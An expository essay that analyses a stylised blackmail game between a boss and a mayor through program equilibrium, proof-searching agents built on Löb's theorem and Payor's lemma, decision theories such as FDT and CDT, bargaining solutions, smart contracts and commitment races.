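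*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct limit-computable strategies. A program can compute such a strategy by producing a series of approximations that eventually settle on the right answer, but there may never be a way to tell how close the latest one is. Some of these strategies approach a Nash equilibrium even when the players don't know which game they are playing. A mayor who used such a program would have to choose when to stop it and act on its latest answer, which might be wrong.

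## Can a program decide by proof instead of by simulation?

A program can sometimes prove what its opponent will do without running it. Every line of a formal proof is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, so a computer can check it. The proofs here are written in a system S, which is either Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) or an extension of it. S can express statements such as "M outputs 1 against C" because numbers can encode programs and what they do.

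This version of the boss's program searches for a proof:

```
C:  check every text of up to k characters
    if one of them is a proof in S that M outputs 1 against C:
        output 1
    otherwise:
        output 0
```

C has only finitely many texts to check, so it halts whatever M is. Two such programs can't send each other into an endless loop, because neither runs the other. If the search fails, C outputs its default action, which here is to leave the mayor alone.

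If S is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, C never blackmails a mayor who refuses, because it blackmails only after finding a proof that she gives in. It may still fail to blackmail a mayor who would have given in. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a program for the prisoner's dilemma that defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. When proofs are limited to k = 10 characters, this program cooperates even with an opponent that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. When k is a billion, enough for about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

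### Löb's theorem

Suppose M works in the same way and gives in only if it finds a proof that C blackmails. C then seems to need a proof that M will find a proof that C will find a proof, and so on. The same problem seems to arise in the prisoner's dilemma version, where each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, but both searches succeed and the programs cooperate if k is large enough. When Critch and colleagues put this version to about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95% guessed that the searches would run out and both programs would defect.

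The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □p for "S contains a proof of p", and S ⊢ p to assert that S does prove p. Löb's theorem is

if S ⊢ (□p → p), then S ⊢ p.

In words, if S can prove the statement "if S proves p, then p is true", then S can prove p. S can therefore prove □p → p only for statements p that it can prove anyway. Since S is sound, □p → p is true for every p, but S can't prove this in general.

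In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call a program FairBot if it cooperates exactly when S proves that its opponent cooperates. They credit Vladimir Slepnev with first showing that FairBot cooperates with itself. Their proof also works for two separately written FairBots. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

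1. S ⊢ □A → B and S ⊢ □B → A, because this is how the programs work.
2. So S ⊢ (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. S ⊢ □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
4. Together, these give S ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, S ⊢ (A and B).

S therefore contains the proofs that both programs are looking for, so both cooperate.

Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself, built with a trick like the one behind quines. Suppose S ⊢ □p → p, and let L be the sentence "if S proves this sentence, then p". If S proves L, it can also prove that it proves L, and from these two results it can prove p. By the assumption about p, p is then true. So if S proves L, then p, which is L itself. S can carry out this argument, so it proves L. It can then prove that it proves L, and p follows.

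Barasz and colleagues put no limit on the length of proofs, which simplifies the mathematics but means that a failed search would never end. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. Let p(k) be a statement that depends on k, such as "two FairBots that check texts of up to k characters cooperate". If S proves that, for all k above some number, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k characters, then S proves p(k) for all large enough k. For the limited FairBots, these proofs are short enough to find.

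Neither FairBot can do better by switching to another program, because soundness guarantees that a FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, and a stray space in the source code doesn't break it. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, or use different proof systems that share enough basic arithmetic. They also prove that modal agents, a wider class of programs, treat two opponents alike if S can prove that the opponents always behave alike. The text-comparing programs in Tennenholtz's folk theorem lack this property.

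### Payor's lemma

A lemma by James Payor gives a shorter route to cooperation, for programs with a slightly different rule:

if S ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then S ⊢ x.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) takes x to be "everyone in the group cooperates". It calls the group trustworthy if □x → x holds, so that a proof that the group cooperates would lead it to cooperate. The lemma applies to a group that cooperates whenever S proves that the group is trustworthy.

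The proof needs no self-referring sentence. If x is true, then □x → x is also true, so a proof of x yields a proof of □x → x. By assumption, a proof of □x → x implies x. A proof of x therefore implies x, which is the statement □x → x. S has now proved this statement, that the group is trustworthy, so by the assumption again it proves x.

According to *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, this makes the proofs of cooperation roughly three times more efficient. The lemma might also extend to programs that reason with probabilities, where Löb's theorem fails, according to the wiki entry *Payor's Lemma*, which describes this as unsettled.

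### Four ways to blackmail by proof

In the blackmail game, each player's best response is to match the other's output. A program can do this by requiring a proof before it outputs 1, or by requiring one before it outputs 0. Each player can use either kind, which gives four pairs of programs. None of these papers covers the blackmail game, so the derivations below are our own. They allow proofs of any length.

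| C's rule | M's rule | Outputs (C, M) | Payoffs (mayor, boss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail only on proof that she gives in | Give in only on proof that he blackmails | (1, 1) | (-10, 20) |
| Hold back only on proof that she refuses | Refuse only on proof that he holds back | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blackmail only on proof that she gives in | Refuse only on proof that he holds back | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
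| Hold back only on proof that she refuses | Give in only on proof that he blackmails | (1, 0) | (-100, -1) |

The top row follows from the five steps for FairBot, with "outputs 1" in place of "cooperates". The second row follows from the same steps with "outputs 0".

In these two rows, both programs have the same default and output the other action, so they output 1 if the default is 0 and 0 if it is 1. Under grounded simulation, by contrast, a shared default always becomes the outcome. In a proof search, the default matters only if the search fails, and Löb's theorem guarantees that both searches succeed. As Barasz and colleagues note, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent for two FairBots. The programs require a proof for only one of the two actions, and this determines which outcome occurs.

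The other two rows depend on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent system like S can't prove its own consistency. This is Löb's theorem with a contradiction as p. The formula □p → p then means that S can't prove a contradiction, so if S could prove □p → p, it would also prove the contradiction.

In the third row, C blackmails only if S proves that M gives in. M gives in exactly when S has no proof that C holds back, so S would have to prove that it lacks a particular proof. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a system that proves it lacks even one proof has proved its own consistency. S can't prove its own consistency, so C finds no proof and holds back. M refuses only if S proves that C holds back, so S would have to prove that it has no proof that M gives in. S can't do that either, so M outputs 1, which means the mayor would have paid if the boss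 had asked.

In the fourth row, C holds back only if S proves that M refuses, and M refuses exactly when S has no proof that C blackmails. S can't prove that it has no such proof, so C blackmails. M gives in only if S proves that C blackmails, which would require S to prove that it has no proof that M refuses. S can't prove this either, for the same reason, so M refuses and the outcome is (-100, -1).

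Kripke semantics, which Barasz and colleagues use for modal agents, confirms all four results. It is a mechanical method that calculates the outputs level by level. At level 0, every claim that S proves something counts as true. At each later level, "S proves p" counts as true only if p was true at every earlier level. The programs' actual outputs are the ones the calculation settles on.

| Programs | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and after |
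|---|---|---|---|
| Both need a proof to output 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Both need a proof to output 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| C needs one to blackmail, M to refuse | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| C needs one to hold back, M to give in | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

If the players could choose only their defaults, the mayor would do best to give in by default. She then gets 0 whichever default the boss chooses, whereas refusing by default gets her -10 or -100. With grounded simulation and a small e, the boss had the advantage.

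But none of the four pairs is a program equilibrium, because in every row at least one player would gain by switching to a rock. Given enough characters, a program that matches its opponent will yield to a rock. The boss would get 20 by using a rock that blackmails, whichever of her two programs the mayor used. The mayor would get 0 by using a rock that refuses, whichever of his two programs the boss used. As with grounded simulation, a mayor who matches the boss rewards him for blackmailing her.

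The boss's program that blackmails only on proof is stable against a refusing rock, at (0, 0). This is the peaceful equilibrium from the original game, and it still holds if a stray space is added to either program's text. Some other games have no equilibrium when the players choose among modal agents. One is matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two actions match and the other wins if they differ. Ordinary matching pennies has an equilibrium in which both players toss fair coins, but *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that the version with modal agents has none, even if the players choose their agents at random.

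### Proving that blackmail would work

Proof search also gives a workable meaning to the condition in pair 1, "M outputs 1 if C outputs 1", even with the "if" of elementary logic. Suppose C blackmails only if it can prove the condition, and M is a refusing rock. If C found a proof, it would output 1, and by soundness M would have to output 1 too. M doesn't, so C finds no proof and outputs 0. This makes the condition true, but C can't prove it.

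A more aggressive version does much worse. Suppose C blackmails unless it can prove "if C blackmails, M refuses". A proof that C does not blackmail would also prove this, since an "if" statement with a false first half is true. Such a proof would make C refrain from blackmail, so by Löb's theorem S proves that C does not blackmail. When k is large enough, C never blackmails anyone, even a mayor who always gives in.

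Critch and colleagues had expected the corresponding program in the prisoner's dilemma to cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues used this argument to show that the corresponding program defects against every program.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Gödel's theorem no longer settles the third and fourth rows of the blackmail table when the length of proofs is limited. If a search of up to k characters fails, S can prove that it fails by checking every candidate. The outcome in those rows then depends on whether any proof of the failure is short enough for the other program to find.

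Critch and colleagues left this question open for two programs in the prisoner's dilemma. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. If 1 stands for cooperating and 0 for defecting, they are C and M in the third row. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect and CupodBot would cooperate. The symmetry between the programs doesn't prove this, because exchanging the two actions in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker, and a short proof about one action might have no equally short counterpart about the other. If symmetry did guarantee that the programs act oppositely, the conjecture would follow, because soundness rules out DupocBot cooperating while CupodBot defects.

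Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap by specifying a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. They added two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol equals 0 and the other 1, without specifying which. They measured a proof's length by counting its symbols. Exchanging the two action symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. They also had to design program names so that the exchange turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's.

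DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. Swapping cooperation and defection turns this statement into "DupocBot defects against CupodBot", which is what CupodBot tries to prove. If both programs have the same limit k, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect despite a proof that it cooperates, which is impossible if the proof system is sound. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The argument works for every k.

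The theorem also settles the clash in the fourth row, because M is DupocBot and C is CupodBot there. It requires the special symbols for actions. If the programs used the numbers 0 and 1 instead, exchanging them could make a valid proof invalid, because 0 and 1 have different arithmetic properties.

Duclaux and colleagues also checked their results in Lean, a programming language with a small core that verifies every step of a proof. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents. Lean's core checks the agents' proofs, but readers still have to trust ten definitions that fix what the theorems mean. Critch and colleagues had assumed that S can verify a proof with another proof whose length is proportional to the original's. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for their own system, and that bound is enough for the limited version of Löb's theorem. They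 settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings of twelve programs, including each program against itself.

The other nine depend on an open question about how long a proof S needs to show that it has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that this needs at least n^a symbols, for some constant a above 0, but nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough.

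### When one side can prove more

The clash in the fourth row depends on the boss and the mayor having equally strong proof systems. Suppose proofs can again have any length, and C uses S while M uses a stronger system, which is S plus the axiom that S is consistent. C still can't prove in S that M refuses, so it blackmails. M can prove that C's search fails, so it gives in, and the payoffs are (-10, 20). If C has the stronger system instead, it can prove that M refuses, so it doesn't blackmail, and the payoffs are (0, 0). The level-by-level method confirms both results.

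A much larger limit on proof length has the same effect. If M's limit allows proofs long enough to check every candidate in C's search, M can prove that the search fails. C would need a short proof that M's far longer search fails, which Friedman and Pudlák's bound rules out when the gap between the limits is large enough. As with time limits under the same tough defaults, the player with less power gets their preferred outcome.

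FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely defect. PrudentBot, another program from Barasz and colleagues, avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot needs a stronger proof system for that second proof, because otherwise two copies of it can't cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues constructed a version with a single system and a limit on proof length, but whether two copies cooperate depends on their open question about consistency.

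### Searching in practice

Checking every possible text is impractical. The search code that Critch and colleagues give uses 100 characters, so there are 10^40 texts of 20 characters. They point out that the programs could try promising proofs first. If both began with the known proof of cooperation, they would finish in a fraction of a second. They conjectured that an ordinary computer could run two such programs using existing proof software. Duclaux and colleagues also consider the full search impractical, and prove theorems about the programs to work out what they do.

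The results that rely on Löb's theorem hold only when k is large enough, and the theorem doesn't give the threshold. If k is too small, both searches fail and both programs output their defaults. Raising k past the threshold moves two programs that need a proof to output 1 from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which lowers the mayor's payoff by 10. It moves two programs that need a proof to output 0 from (1, 1) to (0, 0).

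The other program also has to be easy to reason about. Critch and colleagues note that DupocBot won't cooperate with an opponent whose code is too tangled to analyse, even if that opponent would cooperate. In the blackmail game, tangled code can help or hurt the mayor, depending on what C does when it finds no proof. If C blackmails only when it can prove that M gives in, she can avoid blackmail by making M impossible to analyse, even if M always gives in. But if C blackmails unless it can prove that M refuses, making M impossible to analyse gets her blackmailed, even if M always refuses.

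## Is a commitment to refuse different from a commitment to blackmail?

A program's text doesn't determine what its outputs mean. The rules of the game define C's 1 as blackmail and M's 0 as refusal, and the same programs could equally represent bargaining over a strike or the price of a house. One argument concludes that a commitment to refuse and a commitment to blackmail are therefore logically symmetric. If someone could prove from the programs alone that the mayor can always protect herself by committing, swapping the players and the labels would turn this into a proof that the boss can always get his way by committing. These conclusions contradict each other, so no such proof exists.

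Pair 1 shows how the swap works. There, the boss blackmails only if it will work, and the mayor's program checks for his text and refuses. In the mirror image, the mayor refuses only if it will work:

```
M:  if [C outputs 0 if M outputs 0]:
        output 0
    otherwise:
        output 1

C:  if M's text is the text above:
        output 1
    otherwise:
        (not specified)
```

C finds a match and blackmails. M runs C on M's own text, gets a 1 and gives in, so the payoffs are (-10, 20). As in pair 1, stability depends on the blank line. The pair is stable if that line contains a 1, because C then blackmails everyone. If it contains a 0, the mayor gains 10 by submitting a refusing rock.

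### The payoffs don't swap

If the boss's program always blackmails, refusing leaves the mayor 90 worse off than giving in. If the mayor's program always refuses, blackmailing leaves the boss only 1 worse off than holding back. The two players' payoffs may be in different units, so we should compare each player's possible loss with that same player's possible gain. The mayor risks 90 to save 10, while the boss risks 1 to gain 20.

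As with Ellsberg's critical risks, she therefore needs to be 90% sure that he will back down before she holds out, whereas he needs only about a 5% chance that she will back down before he does the same.

The two positions differ even if we ignore the sizes of the payoffs. When he holds back and she would have given in, both get 0, which is her payoff for winning but his for losing. No relabelling turns her ranking of the outcomes into his. Chicken, by contrast, is symmetric because both drivers rank the outcomes in the same way.

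The two commitments also affect the other side differently when they succeed. A refusal that deters the boss leaves him at 0, as if they had never met, while a threat that works leaves her at -10. In either case, whoever made the commitment loses nothing by keeping it.

So the relabelling argument holds for claims about how programs run, such as which pairs halt, which means we can't prove from the code alone that refusers win. Claims about which pairs are stable, or who loses less by holding out, depend on the payoffs. To call the mayor a victim, we also need a baseline to compare her payoff of -10 with.

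### Looking for a baseline

An early model gives the blackmailer the advantage by assumption. In *The Blackmail Equation*, a LessWrong essay based on a model by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a baron threatens to reveal his affair with a countess unless she pays him 10. Each would lose 100 if he revealed it. He can choose any rule that responds to her decision, but she can only pay or not pay. He assumes that she will know his rule and choose her best response to it. Revealing the affair only if she doesn't pay gets him 10, and none of his other rules gets him more than 0, so he chooses blackmail.

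The essay describes the baron as having a "superior epistemic vantage", meaning that he treats the countess's decision as a response to his rule, while she treats his rule as a fixed fact. Two people can't both have this vantage over each other. If the countess's brother has it over the baron, he can threaten to shoot the baron for blackmailing her, and the baron will back down. The vantage can therefore help someone deter blackmail as well as commit it, which fits the symmetry argument.

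In this model, the baron doesn't care how much he would lose by carrying out his threat, because he is certain that the mayor will pay. If he were uncertain, the loss would matter a great deal. For example, if he would lose 1,000 instead of 1 by exposing her, he would hold back once the probability of her refusing was above 20/1,020, or about 2%.

Blackmail is harder to define than to model. We might call an act blackmail if it would leave the blackmailer worse off but for making someone else do something profitable for the blackmailer, and if that person would rather the blackmailer couldn't do it. This definition covers the boss's threat, but it also covers buying the missing half of an antique pair, which is useless to the buyer, to resell it to the owner of the other half, who would otherwise have bought it for less.

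*Semi-open thread: blackmail* gives a borderline case. A agrees to build B a car for £100, and the contract leaves out the colour because black paint costs £1 and green, which B dislikes, costs £150. A then demands extra money for not painting the car green. This is hard bargaining if the baseline is whatever the contract allows, but blackmail if the baseline is what A would have done with nothing to gain from B.

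*Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* compares blackmail and trade with a default outcome, which is what happens if the other person makes no demand. Blackmail leaves the victim with two options that are both worse than the default, while trade offers something better. The essay then questions why the default should matter, since it is no longer possible once someone has made the demand, and neither are countless other outcomes that nobody uses as a baseline. Without a reason to choose this baseline over others, leaving someone's car intact could count as a gift. The essay's hypothesis is that "blackmail" is just how it feels when your mind has already worked out that you shouldn't cooperate.

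Another baseline, proposed by a commenter, was what the other person would do if they thought you couldn't respond to incentives. By this standard, someone who would have rescued a drowning child anyway but asks for $1,000 first is blackmailing you, while someone who doesn't care about the child is offering a trade. The commenter noticed that this rewards people for becoming cruel, because their threats then count as offers. Another suggestion was to compare the demand with what the person ought to do. But according to *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve* (2012), the blackmailer in the standard case could lawfully sell the information, and it is difficult to explain why demanding money for silence should be a crime.

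A more promising test is whether you would be better off if people knew that you refuse such demands. Suppose a newspaper is about to print the mayor's secrets, and the boss offers to stop it for the usual price. She still gets -10 by paying and -100 by refusing, but now she also gets -100 if he does nothing. A reputation for refusing leaves her 10 better off in the original game and 90 worse off in this one. The default, in which he does nothing, matters even after he has approached her, because her reputation affects how often he does so.

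This test doesn't settle every case either. The owner of half an antique pair would also gain from a reputation for refusing resellers. And if the boss is a rock, a reputation for refusing leaves the mayor at -100 instead of -10, so his demand would count as trade. She would need to know whether he responds to refusals to tell whether he was blackmailing her, so "never give in to blackmail" is useless as advice about rocks.

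### Who listens to a commitment?

A commitment can also be treated as a computation that influences only what responds to it. The mayor can then defeat the boss's commitment by ignoring it, but only in the sense that it no longer influences her output. He still exposes her, and she gets -100.

The effect of her refusal depends on how many other mayors refuse. If a fraction f of mayors refuse, a boss who blackmails all of them gets 20 - 21f per mayor on average. With 21 mayors, he breaks even when 20 refuse. If fewer refuse, he profits, and each mayor who refuses loses 90 by doing so. The conflict between the two commitments becomes a contest between the groups that support them, and the stronger group can make people worse off for joining the other. This is a reason to study how such groups form, but it doesn't show that refusers will win.

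### What should the mayor do once the demand arrives?

A theory of rational choice might break the tie. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected consequences, holding fixed everything the act can't affect. Once the mayor receives the boss's demand, she can no longer prevent it, so the theory recommends that she pay, because paying is the smaller loss. It recommends this even if the boss made the demand only because he predicted that she would pay.

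Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a different rule. They compare an agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators doing the same sum, whose answers must agree although neither causes the other. The mayor should therefore ask which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, counting the boss's prediction of that output as well as her own act. With their notation slightly simplified, the two theories choose the act a that maximises

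causal: E[V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x]
functional: E[V | do(FDT(x) = a)].

Here V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, and "do" changes one variable along with everything that depends on it. In the first formula, the demand is part of x and stays fixed. In the second, changing the procedure's output also changes the boss's prediction, and therefore whether he makes the demand.

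Suppose the boss blackmails her only if he predicts that she will give in, and his prediction is wrong with probability w. If she is disposed to refuse, he blackmails her only by mistake, and she gets -100w on average. If she is disposed to give in, she gets -10(1 - w). Under functional decision theory, she should therefore refuse when w is below 1/11, or about 9%.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, gives the same answer. An agent following it chooses a policy, which assigns an act to each possible observation, without first updating on what it has seen. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) applies this reasoning to a related blackmail problem and concludes that it is better to build an agent that refuses. Neither theory recommends refusing every demand. If the mayor knows that the boss is a rock, the demand will arrive whatever her policy is, so she should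 pay.

The theories differ much less on which program to submit. C reads M before it acts, so the mayor's choice of program causes the boss's output. If she expects version (a) of the conditioner, causal decision theory also recommends a program that refuses. The theories differ again only if she can choose again after the demand. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* similarly argues that functional and causal decision theory address different games, and suggests the name "commitment theory" for what LessWrong writers have been developing.

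### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects to choosing as if the demand might not have arrived. Suppose you could avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you knew nothing similar would ever happen again. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well, but not perfectly. Schwarz thinks you would be insane to refuse. People who refuse may be less likely to receive such demands, but you have already received one. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

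A commenter replied that functional decision theory would recommend paying if the demand was small enough relative to the blackmailer's unreliability. If ruin costs $100,000, refusing to pay $1 is better only if the chance that a refuser would be blackmailed anyway is below about one in 100,000. Schwarz answered that a blackmailer could still be reliable enough, and that the theory would then recommend ruin over losing a dollar. The commenter's point makes Schwarz's example much rarer but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

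Schwarz also disputes the claim that followers of functional decision theory do better. Among people who have received the demand, those who pay do better, and those who refuse come out ahead only if we count the demands they never receive. He accepts that selfish people who follow the theory will often do better on average across a population, but he prefers to compare theories within each decision problem, however it came about. Another commenter pointed out that if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, a person who would refuse never receives the demand, so nobody who refuses it can be compared with those who pay.

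Schwarz's critics also suggested that the person considering the demand might exist only in the blackmailer's prediction. He replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. For programs, though, the suggestion is literally true, because version (a) of C runs M on the same text that M receives in the game. M therefore can't refuse in the simulation and then pay in the game, unless it tosses a coin. This is a good reason to submit a program that refuses, but it doesn't show that a person who knows the demand is real should also refuse.

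Another problem with measuring success is that someone might punish people just for using functional decision theory. Schwarz notes that it would then be unwise to build an agent that used it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider such tests unfair because they depend on how the agent decides. They accept tests that depend on predictions of what the agent will do. But in the program game, a boss who compares program texts is applying the kind of test they exclude, since he can blackmail one program and spare another that would have behaved identically.

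### Changing what the mayor wants

Another way to build an agent that resists blackmail, Schwarz suggests, is to keep causal decision theory and change the agent's preferences. For example, a proud mayor might rather be exposed than pay. Pruss (2015), in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, develops a similar idea with an agent who can make outcomes worse for himself but not better. The agent might do this by making a promise, or by building a robot that hurts him if he gives in.

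The mayor's penalty for giving in has to be more than 90 for causal decision theory to recommend refusing. If it is 95, giving in gets her -105 and refusing gets her -100. She can't cancel the penalty when the demand arrives. She could make refusing worse than -105, but then she would give in and end up with -105 instead of -100. Pruss points out that an ordinary policy lacks this protection, because an agent can drop it as soon as doing so gives a better outcome.

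But the boss can also set a penalty for himself. If he would lose 2 by leaving her alone, he would prefer blackmail even if he were certain she would refuse, since refused blackmail gives him -1 and leaving her alone gives him -2. If both players set their penalties without seeing the other's, he blackmails and she refuses.

### When both sides choose policies

The mayor and the boss can both use functional decision theory. It seems to protect the mayor because the boss's prediction depends on her procedure. But if the boss treats her response as depending on his procedure, he will conclude that a policy of blackmailing regardless gets him 20, because she will predict it and pay. If both assume they have the baron's vantage, each treating the other as the one who responds, he blackmails, she refuses, and they get (-100, -1).

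The formula doesn't determine who has the vantage. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a graph showing how a change in one procedure's output would affect everything else. They say that working out how to construct such a graph may be the largest open problem for their theory. Schwarz doubts that the underlying idea makes sense, because it requires supposing that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have, and anything follows from an impossible assumption. The outcome for the boss and the mayor depends on which way the graph's arrow runs between their policies. An arrow from her policy to his leads to (0, 0), and an arrow from his to hers leads to (-10, 20).

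Using the same theory doesn't settle the dispute between the boss and the mayor. Two identical prisoners in the same position can reason that they will make the same choice. But the boss and the mayor face different decisions, so a shared procedure can require one to insist and the other to yield, and they still disagree about which of them should yield.

### Would equals meet in the middle?

One tentative guess is that two equally advanced players would recognise that neither has a logical advantage and settle halfway. He would blackmail half the time and she would always pay, for average payoffs of (-5, 10). Programs can make this split stable, but also every other split between (0, 0) and (-10, 20), so the midpoint needs further justification.

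John Nash's bargaining solution of 1950 is a standard way to choose a compromise. It maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If he blackmails with probability p and she always pays, they get (-10p, 20p). The best p depends on what happens if they don't agree:

| Payoffs without an agreement | Best p | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), no dealings | 0 | (0, 0) |
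| (-10, 0), the minimax values | 1/2 | (-5, 10) |
| (-100, -1), blackmail and refusal | 1 | (-10, 20) |

In the first row, any blackmail leaves the mayor worse off than having no agreement, so p must be 0. In the second, the product is (10 - 10p)(20p) = 200p(1 - p), which is largest at p = 1/2. In the third, it is (100 - 10p)(1 + 20p), which rises until p reaches 1. The midpoint is therefore the right compromise only if the minimax values are the right baseline, and a mayor who thinks the boss should have left her alone has no reason to accept that baseline.

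Perhaps the players should imagine that each is equally likely to be the boss or the mayor, with both payoffs measured in the same units. Their average payoff is then (20p - 10p)/2 = 5p, so they would agree that the boss should always blackmail. If paying cost the mayor 30 instead of 10, the average would be -5p, and they would agree that the boss should never blackmail. They would not choose the midpoint in either case.

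Even if the midpoint were fair, the mayor would lose a lot by defending it. When two people have to split $10 and one makes a single offer, the other can discourage unfair offers by sometimes rejecting them. If an even split is fair, accepting an offer of $4 only 83% of the time leaves the proposer with $4.98 on average, slightly less than the $5 from a fair offer. The responder loses an average of 68 cents through these rejections. Now suppose the boss blackmails 60% of the time instead of 50%. To keep his average at 10, the mayor has to refuse about 16% of his demands. That lowers her own average to about -14.6, compared with -6 if she always paid.

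The mayor in the original story also had many potential blackmailers, and a policy of meeting each of them halfway would give more people a reason to look for her secrets. She would lose 100 from twenty such compromises, as much as from being exposed.

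## What happens when the sides commit at different times, or without seeing each other?

In the program game, both texts are fixed before either program reads the other. The people in the story had no such arrangement. The new mayor saw the boss's video before her own hypnosis session, but if it had reached her a day later, both would have been hypnotized and ended up with payoffs of (-100, -1).

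### Committing in turn

Suppose first that the players commit one after another, each seeing the earlier commitments. In *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007), each player commits to a rule that gives an action for every combination of actions by the players who commit later. No rule refers back to an earlier one, so two rules can never wait for each other as the programs in pair 5 do.

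Harrenstein and colleagues call a set of these rules an extortion if each player's rule is the best available, given the rules that earlier players have chosen. With two players, an extortion consists of one promise and some threats. The first player picks a favourite outcome and promises to do their part in it. They also threaten to answer anything else the second player does with the response that hurts the second player most. If the second player would still rather disobey, the first moves on to their next favourite outcome.

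If the boss commits first, his favourite outcome is (-10, 20), so he promises to blackmail the mayor if she gives in. Blackmail is also the most harmful response if she refuses. His best rule is therefore to blackmail her whatever she does, which is the commit-rock, and she gives in. If she commits first, her rule is to refuse any blackmail, so he leaves her alone and they get (0, 0). Committing first is worth 10 to her and 20 to him.

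Harrenstein and colleagues prove that in any two-player game, a player who can commit to a rule that depends on the other player's action does at least as well by committing first as by committing second. This isn't true if players can only commit to a single action. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to rock loses to paper, but one who commits to beating whatever the other plays always wins.

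The theorem also fails with three players. In one example, two players, Row and Mat, do equally well whenever the choice between outcomes matters to them, and a third, Col, wants something else. Mat has no effective threat against Col, so if Mat commits first, Col gets 2 and the others get 1 each. If Row commits first and Mat last, Row can threaten Col, and Row and Mat get 2 each.

Smart contracts make commitments of this kind possible in practice. They are programs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can read them, and their authors can't change them after deploying them. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) calls a commitment "absolute" if it is irrevocable and can depend on the content of other players' commitments. A contract can require the other player to deploy a contract with one exact text.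 It then doesn't need to work out how that contract behaves, which avoids the difficulty that Rice's theorem raises.

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if adding such contracts, in any order, doesn't change the payoffs the players reach by reasoning backwards from the last move. In their simplest example, one player can hand over a coin or keep it, and the other can then start a nuclear war that destroys them both. Without contracts, the threat of war is not credible, so the first player keeps the coin. If the second player can deploy a contract that starts the war unless the coin arrives, the first player hands it over.

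The blackmail game isn't resilient, because a contract that refuses every demand changes the payoffs from (-10, 20) to (0, 0). If the boss can deploy a contract too, he gets his payoff of 20 back only if he deploys before the other player. Part of this result holds more generally. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that adding a contract in last place can never make a vulnerable game resilient, although adding one in first place may block a particular threat.

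They tell a version of the mayor's story about British prime ministers, who write secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. A new prime minister learns that the enemy will read the letter, and that the enemy's submarines have orders to strike if the letter calls for retaliation. Calling for retaliation would therefore cause the attack it was meant to deter.

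The same reasoning applies to contracts for ordinary trade. Landis and Schwartzbach examined two published designs for holding a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. In one, the seller can threaten to send nothing unless the buyer commits to disputing the delivery even if it arrives as promised. Such a dispute costs the buyer a deposit, so the threat works if the goods are worth more to the buyer than the price and deposit together. The seller earns nothing extra, so a seller would have to be at least slightly malicious to try it. The other design is resilient because it sends disputes to an arbiter that sometimes makes mistakes, so a seller who forced a false dispute might end up worse off.

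### Racing to commit

In both of these models, someone else decides who commits first. When the players can choose their own timing, each has a reason to hurry. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that this can make agents commit before they have thought the commitment through. The argument concerns agents who care only about the consequences of their actions, not about how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to yield, and will yield to any credible threat. Each therefore gains by committing before learning what the others have committed to.

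The blackmail payoffs show how strong the incentive is. Suppose each player must either commit now, without knowing what the other has done, or wait and let the other commit first. With the same thresholds as in the original game, the mayor commits if she thinks the boss is less than 10% likely to be committing now, and he commits unless he thinks she is more than about 95% likely to be. If each thinks there is only a 5% chance that the other is committing now, both correctly calculate that they should commit, and they get (-100, -1) because both misjudged the other.

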